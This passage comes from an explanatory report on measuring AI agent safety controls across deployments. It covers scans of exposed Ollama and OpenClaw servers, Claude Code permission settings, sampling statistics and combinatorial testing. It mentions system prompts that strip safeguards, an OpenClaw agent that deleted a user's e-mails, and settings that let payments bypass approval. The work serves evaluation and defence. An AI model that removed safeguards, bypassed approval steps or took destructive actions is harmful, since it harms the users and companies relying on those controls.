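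The office-agent vendor might well be able to prove a narrow statement, such as "the bank tool never releases a payment without a recorded approval". A well-designed proof could cover every setting of that tool, but not the accounting package, the bookkeeper who acts on an e-mail, or a manager who approves 90 payments without reading them.

Proving that the whole agent is safe would be much harder. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) accepts that someone could in principle prove one particular agent safe, but it proves that any general method for certifying agents will miss some safe ones. An agent that fails certification may therefore still be safe.

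### When measurements show that the settings do not matter

The last argument is the most practical for ordinary software. The evaluator changes the settings that differ between customers, measures the control again, and finds no difference large enough to matter. This requires an equivalence test, like the one for scaffolds, run at the values customers use.

A large test can contain little of this evidence. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) checked whether 281 pieces of code written by AI agents would still pass their tests under restricted settings, and all of them did. But the configuration had changed for only 59 of them. At 95% confidence, no failures in 59 cases would normally rule out a failure rate above about 5%, compared with about 1% for 281 cases. The 59 came from 25 tasks, and solutions to the same task tend to pass or fail together, so the true uncertainty is probably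 larger. The paper states that the result gives no assurance of safety.

Results for one model may not hold for another. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested a scaffold that instructs a model to help users check its answers, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. The scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00, but GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. An evaluator who had tested only GPT-4o would have concluded that the scaffold makes no difference. The comparison covered only 180 conversations across three models and four scaffolds, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.42 to the maximum score.

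Settings that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) investigates this with a simulated banking agent, combining changes to its memory, instructions and tools that were acceptable on their own. The same could easily happen with the payment agent. Connecting an accounting package might be harmless while the system prompt forbids payments through it, and a shorter prompt without that rule might be harmless in an office that doesn't have the package. If a company makes both changes, the agent can make payments through the package with no safeguard.

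The vendor would have to test combinations to look for such pairs. Five settings with three options each produce 243 setups, so the argument is strongest for a few settings that have little to do with the control. The vendor could probably show that the color of the approval button makes no difference, but it could not dismiss the choice of payment tools, because that choice determines whether the control runs.

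### A chatbot with one operator

A chatbot that one company runs on its own website is a much better candidate for a single test. Everyone uses the same service, and customers cannot install it incorrectly. At any given moment, the population may contain only one deployment.

Extra trials are also more useful here. With only one deployment, the variation between deployments (D in the error formula D + T/n) is zero, so the evaluator can keep reducing the remaining error, T/n, by running more trials.

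The attempts still have to resemble what users do. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that safety tests often use handwritten or deliberately provocative prompts, which are unrepresentative of what a model will receive. At OpenAI, they simulate the new model's deployment as realistically as possible before release.

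The evaluator should also test the chatbot through the website, as an ordinary user would. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compared the chat window with the API, the connection that software developers use, and found that both this choice and the use of web search affected safety test results. The study covered one family of models and two sets of questions, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

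A single deployment can still be several systems behind one address. The company may send some users to a different version, or apply different filters in different countries. If so, D is no longer zero, and the evaluator needs to make attempts from several accounts and places, at different times of day.

The service will also change. Abraham and Bucknall examined seven chatbot operators, and none disclosed which dated version of its model the chatbot was using, so an outside evaluator may not know when a result no longer applies. The claim should give the dates of the test, and the evaluator should regularly repeat a fixed set of requests to detect changes.

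The result may not hold when other companies build the same model into their own products. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, adds content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not have. Each company that adds its own instructions, tools or filters creates another deployment, and a claim that covers those products needs evidence from them too.

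## Finding out which deployments exist

An evaluator needs a list of the deployments to collect that evidence, and often nobody has a complete one. The office-agent vendor knows which companies pay it directly, but resellers may have supplied hundreds more, and some customers will have set up a second copy for a subsidiary without telling the vendor.

### Where to look

An evaluator cannot select a deployment that is missing from the sampling frame, however carefully they draw the sample. Each source used to build the frame leaves out a different group of deployments.

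| Source | What an evaluator can learn | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor and customer records | Who bought the product, and often which edition | Resellers' customers, free copies and extra installations; the settings in use |
| Usage telemetry (reports that software sends to its maker) | Versions, settings and activity of running copies | Copies that are offline or whose owners turned reporting off |
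| Internet scans | Which machines answer requests from strangers | Machines behind a firewall or on a private network |
| Surveys | Private deployments, and the reasons for their settings | People who don't reply; settings they misremember |
| App stores | Roughly how many people installed the product | Copies installed another way; settings; whether anyone still uses the app |
| Public code repositories | The exact text of settings files | Private projects; whether anyone runs the published settings |

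For the office agent, a sensible order is to start with the billing records, ask the resellers for theirs, add the telemetry, and then remove duplicates and companies that have stopped using the product.

The overlap between two lists gives a rough estimate of how many companies are on neither. Suppose 1,700 companies are in the billing records, 1,200 are in the telemetry and 1,020 are in both. The billing records then contain 85% of the companies in the telemetry. If they contain 85% of all companies too, the total is 1,700 / 0.85 = 2,000. The two lists together name 1,880, so about 120 companies are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by tagging one catch and counting the tags in the next:

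total ≈ (size of list 1 × size of list 2) / number on both.

The formula assumes that being on one list does not affect a company's chance of being on the other. If companies that buy through resellers also tend to turn telemetry off, the real total is higher than 2,000.

### A scan of exposed Ollama machines

Ollama is a free program for running language models on one's own computer. It has no customer list, so researchers have searched the internet for copies. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 SentinelLABS study done with Censys, a company that scans the internet continuously, found 175,108 hosts (computers that answered as Ollama) in 130 countries over 293 days.

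Of the observed weight formats, 72% were 4-bit and 19% were 16-bit. A safety test on 16-bit weights therefore matches only a minority of these copies, and compression can change how often a model gives harmful answers. The percentages refer to formats, not hosts, because one host can store several models.

About 48% of hosts reported that they supported tool calling. A host can support tools without having any connected, so SentinelLABS overstates the evidence when it treats this figure as a sign that the machines are set up to take action.

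At least 201 of the 175,108 hosts, or about 0.1%, had a standard system prompt that removes safeguards. The overall share of hosts without safeguards can't be calculated from these figures, because the researchers could read only the prompts that hosts revealed and do not say how many hosts revealed one.

The bigger limitation is that a scan can find only exposed machines. Ollama normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so a machine appears in the scan only if its owner changed that setting or installed Ollama in a way that changed it. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual setup with Docker, a tool for packaging software, opens Ollama to every network the machine is on.

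Internet scans cannot find an Ollama server that a company runs behind a firewall, however long they run. The results therefore cannot show what private deployments are like, or in which direction they differ from public ones. Owners of private deployments may be more careful about security in general, but people who want a model without safeguards also have no need to put it online.

Even the number of exposed machines is uncertain. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 21,100 hosts on one day in September 2025. Many were running implausibly many other services, which suggested they were honeypots (decoys that security teams set up to attract attackers). Excluding hosts with more than 45 services left about 10,600. Over a quarter of the Ollama instances were not on the program's default port (the numbered channel where other software expects to find it), so a scan of that port alone would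 have missed them.

Xu and colleagues scanned only the default port, but they scanned it every day for a year. They counted 152,137 different addresses over the year and 16,059 on the last day. The median address appeared on 5 days, and 26.4% appeared on just one. An evaluator who drew from the full year's list would find about nine in ten of the addresses no longer active. Some of the machines may only have changed address, since internet providers often give home computers new ones.

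This turnover can also make it look as if operators are installing fixes. In 2025, Ollama fixed a flaw that let users bypass authentication, and the share of copies running an older version fell from 61% to 41% in about two months. But when Xu and colleagues tracked individual addresses for five such fixes, no more than 2.9% of those running outdated versions had upgraded by the end of the study. Most of the improvement came from old machines disappearing and new ones arriving with newer software.

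### Choosing what to count

In the SentinelLABS scan, 13% of hosts produced nearly 76% of the 7.23 million observations, an average of about 240 per host. Another 36% of hosts appeared only once and together produced less than 1%. An evaluator who samples hosts at random will therefore pick one of the frequently observed hosts 13% of the time, but sampling observations at random raises that to nearly 76%.

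The two methods select different kinds of deployment. Counting every address equally gives a lot of weight to short experiments, while counting days gives more weight to servers that somebody keeps running. Among the addresses that Xu and colleagues saw on only one day, at least 27% belonged to the largest cloud companies and 4% to smaller hosting firms that rent out virtual servers. Among those they saw on more than 180 days, the shares were 5% and 21%.

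For the office agent, suppose the 600 companies where the control fails are mostly larger firms, because larger firms are more likely to connect an accounting package. The figures are invented.

| What to count | 1,400 companies where the control works | 600 companies where it fails | Share protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 1,400 | 600 | 70% |
| Users | 14,000 (10 each) | 24,000 (40 each) | 37% |
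| Payments a month | 140,000 (100 each) | 420,000 (700 each) | 25% |
| Money paid a month | $280 million ($200,000 each) | $2.4 billion ($4 million each) | 10% |

All four percentages come from the same formula,

weighted success rate = Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where pᵢ is the control's success rate in deployment i and wᵢ is the weight of that deployment: 1, or its number of users, payments or dollars.

The right weight depends on the claim. The vendor makes a promise to each company on its website, so the 70% is the relevant figure for that claim. An insurer that would have to repay the lost money should care more about the 10%. Money is still only a rough measure of possible harm, since a loss that a large firm barely notices could bankrupt a small one.

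If the small firms had the uncovered connections, the order would reverse, so no weighting is always the cautious choice. The evaluator should choose the weighting before testing, because a vendor that chooses afterwards can pick the most flattering one. Recording each deployment's size in the frame also lets readers with a different question recalculate the result.

The choice of what to count doesn't always affect the ranking. In the SentinelLABS scan, the three most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, in that order, whether the researchers counted observations, hosts or days.

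### Why the OpenClaw counts disagree

People run OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's e-mails, on their own machines. It spread so quickly in early 2026 that several security companies tried to count the copies reachable from the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched for the title of the agent's control page. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* began with the same title and then searched for the page's favicon, the small icon in a browser tab. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* describes how the security-ratings company Bitsight scanned the agent's default port every day and counted the distinct copies.

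| Count by | When (2026) | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Page titles | 21,639 |
| SecurityScorecard | Early February | Page titles | 24,034 |
| SecurityScorecard | Early February | Icons | 40,214 |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Distinct copies on the default port | Over 30,000 |

The two title searches roughly agree. SecurityScorecard presents the rise from 24,034 to 40,214 as growth during a day of research, but its researchers also switched from searching by title to searching by icon, so the figures do not show how much of the rise was actual growth.

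The agent changed its name twice in January, which makes titles a poor way to track it. Censys searched only for the two older names. That probably mattered little on 31 January, a day after the final change, but in SecurityScorecard's later title data 22% of copies already had the new name. Repeating the Censys search in the spring could have made OpenClaw appear to decline just because people were updating it.

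The count here also depends on whether the unit is a copy or an address. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* gives SecurityScorecard's original count of addresses as 28,663, well below the 40,214 copies. SecurityScorecard later raised the number of addresses on its page to 42,900 but left the 40,214 in place, so the page now mixes figures from different dates. Its breakdown by hosting company covers 4,574 addresses, but the figures for the ten companies listed add up to 7,122. Either some addresses were counted twice or the figures come from different samples.

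Later totals are even further apart. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats a report of more than 500,000 internet-facing copies in late March. The country figures in Bitsight's undated *Openclaw Products Global Footprint* imply about 70,000. An evaluator should find out how and when the copies were counted before using either total as a population size.

All these scans probably miss most copies on home computers. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* found 98.6% of its detected copies on cloud or hosting networks, even though the agent's designers meant it to run on a personal device. Many owners also reach their agent through a private tunnel, which a scan does not reveal, and Censys knows of no reliable figure for how many do.

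Censys and SecurityScorecard also disagree about the default network setting. Censys reports that a new copy accepts connections only from its own machine, while SecurityScorecard reports that it listens on every network, including the internet.

The project's documentation largely settles this. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the agent accepts only local connections by default on an ordinary computer. Inside a container, the kind of package that Docker runs, it accepts connections from any network by default, because otherwise traffic from outside the container could not reach it. The documentation may have changed since February, but *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026) checked that month's code and found the same defaults. Censys was therefore right about ordinary installations and SecurityScorecard about Docker. The check of February's code does not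 cover the older versions that many exposed copies were running.

A reachable copy may be closed to strangers. Most of those that Censys found required an access token, and according to the current documentation, the agent will not start on a wider network without authentication. But Cruz found that the version tested accepted the single letter "a" as a token, and that versions from before the last name change could run with no authentication. A useful frame for OpenClaw would therefore record each copy's version, installation method and authentication setting.

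### How people set their agents' permissions

Telemetry can show how often an agent asks before it acts, which none of these scans can. The best published figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which covers the programming agent Claude Code. In June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking.

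Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any command and another 43% allow something nearly equivalent, such as running any Python program. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote a rule, and the share of all users with such broad rules differs by a factor of two between the two readings.

The 25% and the 49.5% also count different things, sessions and users. Someone who starts 50 sessions a week counts 50 times in the first figure and once in the second. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a command, which includes anyone who did so only once, on a trial project.

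Leaving the prompts on does not guarantee much scrutiny, since users approved 97% of them. Most of the requests were probably harmless, but when Anthropic had a research vendor insert one clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% rejected it. The testers had less to lose in a test environment than they would on their own projects. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that the prompts worked badly.

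On 14 August, the new default took effect for new sessions on several plans, unless users had chosen another setting. The June figures may therefore describe settings that many of those users no longer have.

Outsiders without telemetry can look at public code. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from GitHub. Of these, 14.5% let the agent run any Python program, 22.2% let it delete files, and 2.6% let it run any command. Only 1.1% contained a rule that forbade anything.

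Developers normally keep these files out of public projects, so the sample contains only people who published theirs. They may be unusually careless about permissions too, or they may be hobbyists with little to protect.

UpGuard's press release reported a share of files as "one in five developers". If a developer has ten projects and allows any Python program in one of them, the rule appears in 10% of that developer's files, but a count of developers who have ever allowed it would include that developer. This difference in units may partly explain why Anthropic's percentages are so much higher than UpGuard's. Anthropic also collected its data about five months later, when such rules were becoming more common.

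Separate files do not always reflect separate decisions either. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found that 10.1% of agent configuration files in public projects were exact copies of files in other projects. Three quarters of the matching pairs were in different organizations, so one person's choice can appear in the data many times. 58% of the files had never changed since their owners first published them, and some of those may belong to abandoned projects.

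A search by file name can also return projects that have no agent. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) gives the example of CONVENTIONS.md. Instructions for one agent are often stored under that name, but many projects use it for advice to human programmers.

### Owners who refuse

Finding a deployment does not give the evaluator permission to test it. Suppose the vendor invites all 2,000 companies, 500 agree, and the control works in 450 of those, or 90%. The true figure is still 1,400 out of 2,000, so the control works in only 950 of the 1,500 companies that refused, or 63%. This is volunteer bias. As with the hospitals that chose to take the Leapfrog test, the companies that agree are likely to be the ones that look after their settings. The size of the error is

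share who refuse × (success rate among volunteers − success rate among refusers),

which here is 0.75 × (90 − 63.3) = 20 percentage points.

The evaluator sees only the 90% success rate among the 500 companies that took part. The rate across all 2,000 could be anywhere from 22.5% (450 out of 2,000), if the control failed at every company that refused, to 97.5%, if it worked at all of them. This range spans 75 points because 75% of the companies refused, so testing the volunteers more thoroughly does not narrow it. Persuading another 500 companies to take part would reduce it to 50 points.

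Telemetry can also be limited to volunteers. Anthropic compared how often serious unintended harm occurred with and without human approval, using only accounts that had agreed to let it analyze their data. Companies with valuable secrets are probably less likely to agree, and an agent's mistakes could do them more harm.

The vendor can often reduce the uncertainty with facts it already has. If 20% of the volunteers have connected an accounting package but 60% of the companies that refused have, the 90% figure is almost certainly too high. For future customers, the vendor can add a contract clause that allows safety tests. Otherwise the evaluator should publish the number of refusals next to the result, or limit the claim to companies that accept testing.

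Some owners refuse for good reasons. A settings file can identify people. UpGuard found 8,341 permissions that included a person's username, and some files also revealed the person's legal name or employer. A list of companies whose payments bypass the approval step would also be very useful to a thief.

The evaluator can draw a sample without company names, using only a code number, the version, the connected tools, the approval setting and the company's size for each deployment. The vendor can keep the key that links codes to companies and send the invitations, or an independent party can do both if the evaluator has reason to distrust the vendor.

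Researchers who scan the internet disagree about what they should send to other people's machines without permission. Xu and colleagues requested only each machine's version and list of models, sent no prompts, and published totals without addresses. Censys sent two questions to the models on all 10,600 hosts. About 1,500 hosts responded, and some responses revealed what the owner used the model for, such as religious or mental-health advice.

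Testing a safety control is much more intrusive than either of these, because an attempted payment on a stranger's agent could move real money. Evaluators often can't ask the owner for permission first, since an internet address rarely identifies the owner. SentinelLABS could not classify the type of network for up to 19% of its hosts. A scan can help an evaluator decide which configurations to look for, but the deployments to test have to come from a list that includes a contact who can give permission.

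## Choosing which deployments to test and how many

Suppose the evaluator has a complete list of the 2,000 companies that use the office agent, every company has agreed to a test, and the budget covers 100 of them. To estimate how often the control fails, the evaluator should draw the 100 companies at random. To find as many faults as possible for the vendor to fix, choosing companies with unusual settings works better.

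Plant inspectors make the same choice when a load of timber reaches a port. They follow *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), a standard issued under the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC). An inspector looking for nematodes (tiny worms) may go straight to the wet part of the load, where they are most likely to be, but then can't say what share of the whole load has them. The standard also warns that units picked without a proper random procedure may not be random, because inspectors can be biased without noticing it. Similarly, an evaluator who picks 100 companies from memory will probably favor those that answer e-mails.

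### Ways to draw a random sample

In simple random sampling, every company has the same chance of selection. The evaluator numbers the 2,000 companies, draws 100 of the numbers at random by computer, and tests the control at those companies. The share where it works is the estimate for all 2,000. If the true share is 70%, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points.

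Stratified sampling can reduce that error without a larger sample. The evaluator sorts the companies into groups, called strata, and draws at random from each. Suppose 700 companies have connected an accounting package and 1,300 have not, and the control works in 140 of the first group and 1,260 of the second, still 1,400 in total. If the evaluator draws 35 companies from the first group and 65 from the second, in proportion to the groups' sizes, the standard error falls to about 2.7 points. A simple random sample would need about 280 companies to match that error.

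The gain comes from preventing an unlucky draw with too many companies of one kind, so it depends on choosing groups that differ in how well the control performs. Grouping companies by the first letter of their names, for example, would not help.

Size-weighted sampling suits a claim about the share of money a control protects, rather than the share of companies. Each company is selected with a probability proportional to the amount it pays out, so one that pays $4 million a month is 20 times as likely to be chosen as one that pays $200,000. The unweighted average of the results then estimates the share of money protected. This is useful when a few large companies account for most of the money, because a simple random sample could easily miss them all.

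Sometimes a small group matters more than its share of the population. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 companies use the agent for transfers of over $1 million. A simple random sample of 100 would include two of them on average, with a 13% chance of including none. The evaluator can instead test 20 of these 40 companies and 80 of the other 1,960.

This is called oversampling, and the evaluator has to correct for it afterwards. Each tested company counts for the number of companies it represents, which is one divided by its chance of selection:

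estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ),

where N is the number of companies in the population, πᵢ is the chance that company i had of entering the sample, and yᵢ is 1 if the control failed there and 0 if it worked.

| Group | Companies | Tested | Failed | Each tested company represents | Estimated failures in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers over $1 million | 40 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
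| All others | 1,960 | 80 | 8 | 24.5 | 196 |
| Total | 2,000 | 100 | 18 | | 216 |

The corrected estimate of the failure rate is 216 out of 2,000, or 10.8%. Without the correction, it would appear to be 18%. Oversampling raises the standard error of the overall estimate slightly, from about 3.1 to 3.3 percentage points, but it also shows the evaluator that the control failed in half of the high-value companies tested. The loss of precision is worth accepting when failures in the small group would do much more damage than failures elsewhere.

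The correction works only if the evaluator selects companies at random within each group. If a salesperson recommends the 20 companies, nobody knows each company's chance of selection, so weighting cannot correct the estimate.

Travel costs may tempt the evaluator to pick a few resellers and test many customers of each. This is cluster sampling, and it is a legitimate random method if the evaluator draws the resellers at random. But a reseller often installs the same settings everywhere, so its customers tend to pass or fail together. The effective sample size is roughly

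n / [1 + (b − 1)ρ],

where n is the number of companies tested, b is the number tested per reseller and ρ is the correlation between results from the same reseller. With 60 companies from three resellers and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample is about six companies.

### More deployments or more trials in each?

So far the control has either always worked or always failed in each company, so a few trials in each would be enough. Many controls work only some of the time, and the evaluator must then decide how to divide the trials among the deployments.

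Let pᵢ be the control's true success rate in deployment i. Across the population, these rates have mean μ and variance D (the between-deployment variation). The evaluator draws n deployments at random, runs m trials in each, and averages the n measured rates.

The rate measured in one deployment differs from μ for two reasons:

1. The deployment may be better or worse than average. This contributes a variance of D.
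2. The trials may have been lucky or unlucky. For pass-or-fail trials, this contributes pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/m. Averaged over all deployments it is T/m, where T is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Luck in the trials averages out to zero whichever deployment the evaluator has drawn, so the two variances simply add up to D + T/m. Averaging n independently drawn deployments divides the sum by n:

variance of the estimate = D/n + T/(nm).

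More trials per deployment reduce only the second term, while more deployments reduce both.

Suppose the average success rate is 66% and the standard deviation between deployments is 15 percentage points, close to the figures for hospital prescription alerts. Then D = 0.15² = 0.0225. The average of pᵢ² is μ² + D, so T = μ(1 − μ) − D ≈ 0.202.

| Deployments | Trials in each | Total trials | Standard error (points) |
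|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 15.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.1 |

Running 20 trials on each of 50 deployments gives an estimate almost six times as precise as running 10,000 trials on one randomly chosen deployment, and uses a tenth as many trials.

The evaluator should calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the 50 deployments' measured rates by √50. Treating the 1,000 trials as independent would understate the standard error, giving 1.5 percentage points instead of 2.6.

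The table might suggest testing as many companies as possible with one trial in each. But arranging access to a company takes time, and a further trial there is cheap. If access costs as much as C trials, the most precise result for a given budget comes from running

m = √(C × T/D)

trials in each company. In this example, if access costs as much as 100 trials, the best number is about 30. The evaluator won't know D in advance, so a pilot with perhaps ten companies is a good way to get a rough value.

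An evaluator cannot tell from the average alone how the variation divides between the two terms. NIST gives an example from AI benchmarks, with questions in place of deployments. A set of language models scored about 83% on each of two tasks, one about reading small tables and one about judging logical arguments. On the table task, the models were more consistent when repeating the same question, but their results varied more between questions. An evaluator would therefore gain relatively more from adding questions to the table task and from repeating questions in the logic task.

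All of this assumes random selection. A hand-picked deployment adds a bias, which is the difference between its true success rate and the population's average. If the control works 95% of the time in the vendor's own office and 66% of the time on average, an estimate from that office will be about 29 points too high, even after a million trials. Adding more hand-picked deployments doesn't remove the bias either. If the vendor offers 50 reference customers whose average is 80%, the evaluator will get a precise estimate of 80%.

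### What a sample without failures supports

A vendor may be less interested in an average than in showing that hardly any company has a faulty control. Call a company "failing" if unapproved payments can get through there, and suppose for now that the test always reveals this. If a share q of all companies is failing, one randomly drawn company passes with probability 1 − q, and all n companies in a sample pass with probability

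(1 − q)ⁿ.

To support the claim "at most 5% of companies are failing" at 95% confidence, the evaluator needs a sample so large that a clean result would have a probability of 5% or less if 5% of companies were failing. So 0.95ⁿ must be at most 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4.

The evaluator therefore needs to test 59 companies and find none that fail. The same calculation for "at most 1%" gives 299. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives roughly the same limits, about 5% for 59 companies and about 1% for 299.

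For the payment agent, 5% still means up to 100 companies where money could leave without approval. Getting down to 1%, or 20 companies, takes about five times as many visits. The required number of visits is slightly lower for a population of 2,000, because each company tested leaves fewer untested. The IPPC tables give 58 visits for 5% and 277 for 1%.

The required sample hardly grows with the population. For 200,000 companies, the tables give 59 and 298. A fixed percentage, such as "test 2% of customers", is therefore a poor rule. If 10% of the units in a shipment have pests, a 2% sample has a 19% chance of finding any in a shipment of 100 units and a 99.8% chance in a shipment of 3,000.

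A real test can miss a failing company. If a fraction q of companies fail and the test detects each failing company with probability s, a randomly chosen company will show a failure with probability sq, and the chance of finding no failures in a sample of n companies is (1 − sq)ⁿ.

| Chance that the test detects a failing company | Companies needed for "at most 5%" | Companies needed for "at most 1%" |
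|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 299 |
| 80% | 74 | 373 |
| 50% | 119 | 598 |

The number of attempts affects this chance. If the control in a failing company lets through a fraction f of unapproved payments, m attempts will reveal it with probability

s = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

If one payment in ten gets through, 20 attempts detect the problem 88% of the time. If one in fifty gets through, 20 attempts detect it only 33% of the time, and the evaluator would need to test 179 companies without seeing a payment get through to support the claim that at most 5% of companies have the problem.

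If the money leaves through an accounting package that the test doesn't cover, s is zero, so even a clean result from all 2,000 companies gives no evidence about that route.

The calculation also fails if the vendor repeats the draw until it gets a sample with no failures. If 5% of companies fail, a sample of 59 has no failures about 5% of the time. A vendor that draws ten separate samples has a 39% chance of getting at least one clean result to publish. The IPPC standard calls repeating a correctly drawn sample to get a different result "unacceptable".

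A vendor that expects an occasional failure can plan to allow one. Finding no more than one failure among 93 sampled companies also supports a failure rate of "at most 5%", provided the evaluator chooses this rule before testing.

### Covering every pair of settings

Random sampling is a slow way to find a fault that only a few companies have. If a dangerous combination of settings occurs in 1 company in 1,000, a sample of 59 has about a 6% chance of including it. To look for faults, the evaluator can instead choose setups so that every combination of two settings appears at least once.

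Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a NIST guide, give a small example with three switches. Here it is with settings of the payment agent:

| Test | Accounting package connected | Batch payments allowed | Short system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Three switches make eight possible setups, but these four cover all pairs, because any two columns contain all four combinations (no-no, no-yes, yes-no and yes-yes). Test 3 will reveal a fault that needs an accounting package and a short prompt. No test sets all three switches to "yes", so a fault that needs that combination will be missed. To be certain of finding it, testers would have to cover every combination of all three settings, which takes all eight setups.

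The savings are much larger for bigger systems. With ten switches there are 1,024 setups, and 13 tests cover every triple. With 34 switches there are about 17 billion setups, but 33 tests are enough because each one checks 5,984 triples at once.

For k settings with v options each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of t settings grows roughly in proportion to

vᵗ × log k.

Adding options to a setting therefore increases the number of tests much more than adding settings does. NIST advises keeping each setting below about ten options and reports building test sets for more than 2,000 settings.

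The tester chose the setups in such a set to differ from each other, whether or not any customer uses them, so the share of tests that fail doesn't estimate how many customers have a problem. Some setups may also be impossible, and the tester has to exclude those before building the set.

### A study that tested every configuration

A method for finding faults is usually hard to judge because nobody knows how many faults it missed. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017), in *Test them all, is it worth it?*, solved this problem for JHipster, a free program that generates web applications. JHipster has 48 options, which cover choices such as the database, login method and build tool. The researchers left out some variants, such as those that use a commercial database, and tested all 26,256 remaining configurations.

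Building the automated test system took two people four months. The tests ran on 80 machines over four nights and used 4,376 hours of computing time. For each configuration, the system generated an application, compiled it, built it and ran its tests.

Of the 26,256 configurations, 9,376 (35.7%) failed. Six faults explained nearly all of these failures. Five needed a combination of two settings and one needed four, so testing each setting separately could not have revealed the cause of any of them. The most common fault appeared whenever a configuration combined the MariaDB database with the Gradle build tool, and it accounted for 37% of the failures.

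Halin and colleagues knew all six faults, so they could compare ways of choosing which configurations to test. The figures with decimals are averages over repeated random draws.

| Selection method | Configurations tested | Faults found, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own choice of popular configurations | 12 | 0 |
| Random | 12 | 2.7 |
| One option off, all others on as far as possible | 34 | 2.4 |
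| Every pair of options | 41 | 5 |
| Random | 41 | 4.5 |
| Every triple of options | 126 | 6 |
| Random | 126 | 5.3 |
| Every combination of four options | 374 | 6 |
| Random | 374 | 5.6 |

The 126 configurations that covered every triple found all six faults, with less than 0.5% of the work of testing every configuration. This took some luck, because one of the faults needs four settings, and covering triples does not guarantee finding it. But that fault affected 1,468 configurations, so any varied set of 126 was very likely to include one of them.

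Random selection did almost as well because most of the faults were common, but it was less reliable at finding rare ones. The rarest of the six affected 128 configurations, about 0.5% of the total, so 126 random draws have only a 46% chance of including one. That fault depended on just two settings, so covering every pair of settings was certain to find it.

Changing one option at a time found fewer faults here than random samples of the same size, because it misses effects that appear only when options are combined. The scaffold experiments showed the same problem.

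Testing the project's own 12 configurations revealed no faults, but the developers had good reason to choose them. Their free testing service could run only five jobs at once, and they wanted quick results after every change. A fault in a popular configuration affects many users and can force an emergency release, while a fault in a rare one can wait. Fewer than 20% of installations used Gradle, so the share of users with a broken application was probably well below the 35.7% failure rate. The lead developer still took that rate seriously, because offering a wide choice of technologies is the product's main purpose.

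If a tester can test only a few configurations, the sensible compromise is to include the most popular ones and choose the rest to differ from each other as much as possible. Halin and colleagues found that 12 configurations chosen only for their differences from each other revealed 2.8 faults on average.

The study may not have found every fault, because its tests ran less than half of the Java code in the generated applications. The faults it did find caused obvious failures, such as an application that would not build, whereas a safety control that silently stops working is harder to notice.

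### How many settings does it take to cause a fault?

Testing every pair of settings would be enough if no fault depended on more than two. Kuhn and colleagues summarize data that NIST researchers collected on this question from several kinds of software. The table shows the percentage of failures that a tester could trigger by setting at most the given number of conditions.

| Conditions | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security |
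|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Covering pairs would have caught between 62% and 97% of these failures, and covering triples between 87% and 99%. In a sixth system, an aircraft collision-avoidance module, pairs accounted for only 53%, but researchers had planted its errors.

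NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* concludes that covering every combination of four to six conditions can be "effectively exhaustive", though it does not guarantee finding every defect. In *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, Kuhn is more cautious and calls the data "certainly not conclusive".

The caution is justified because many of these conditions are values that a user enters, such as a number above some limit, rather than settings that stay the same throughout a deployment. The data also come only from failures that somebody noticed. A fault that needs eight conditions would rarely cause a failure, so it could be missing from the records.

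The age of the product probably matters too. Testing and ordinary use remove the simple faults first, so the remaining ones tend to need more conditions to trigger them. In JHipster, the fault that needed four settings was the last one the project fixed, in late November 2016, about three months after the first. Testing every pair of settings is therefore likely to find a smaller share of the remaining faults in a mature product.

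### Do these results apply to AI systems?

They apply fairly well to the ordinary software around a model. Code determines whether a payment goes through the approval step, so an accounting package that bypasses this step will do so every time. A test set that covers every pair of the agent's settings is a good way to find such bypasses.

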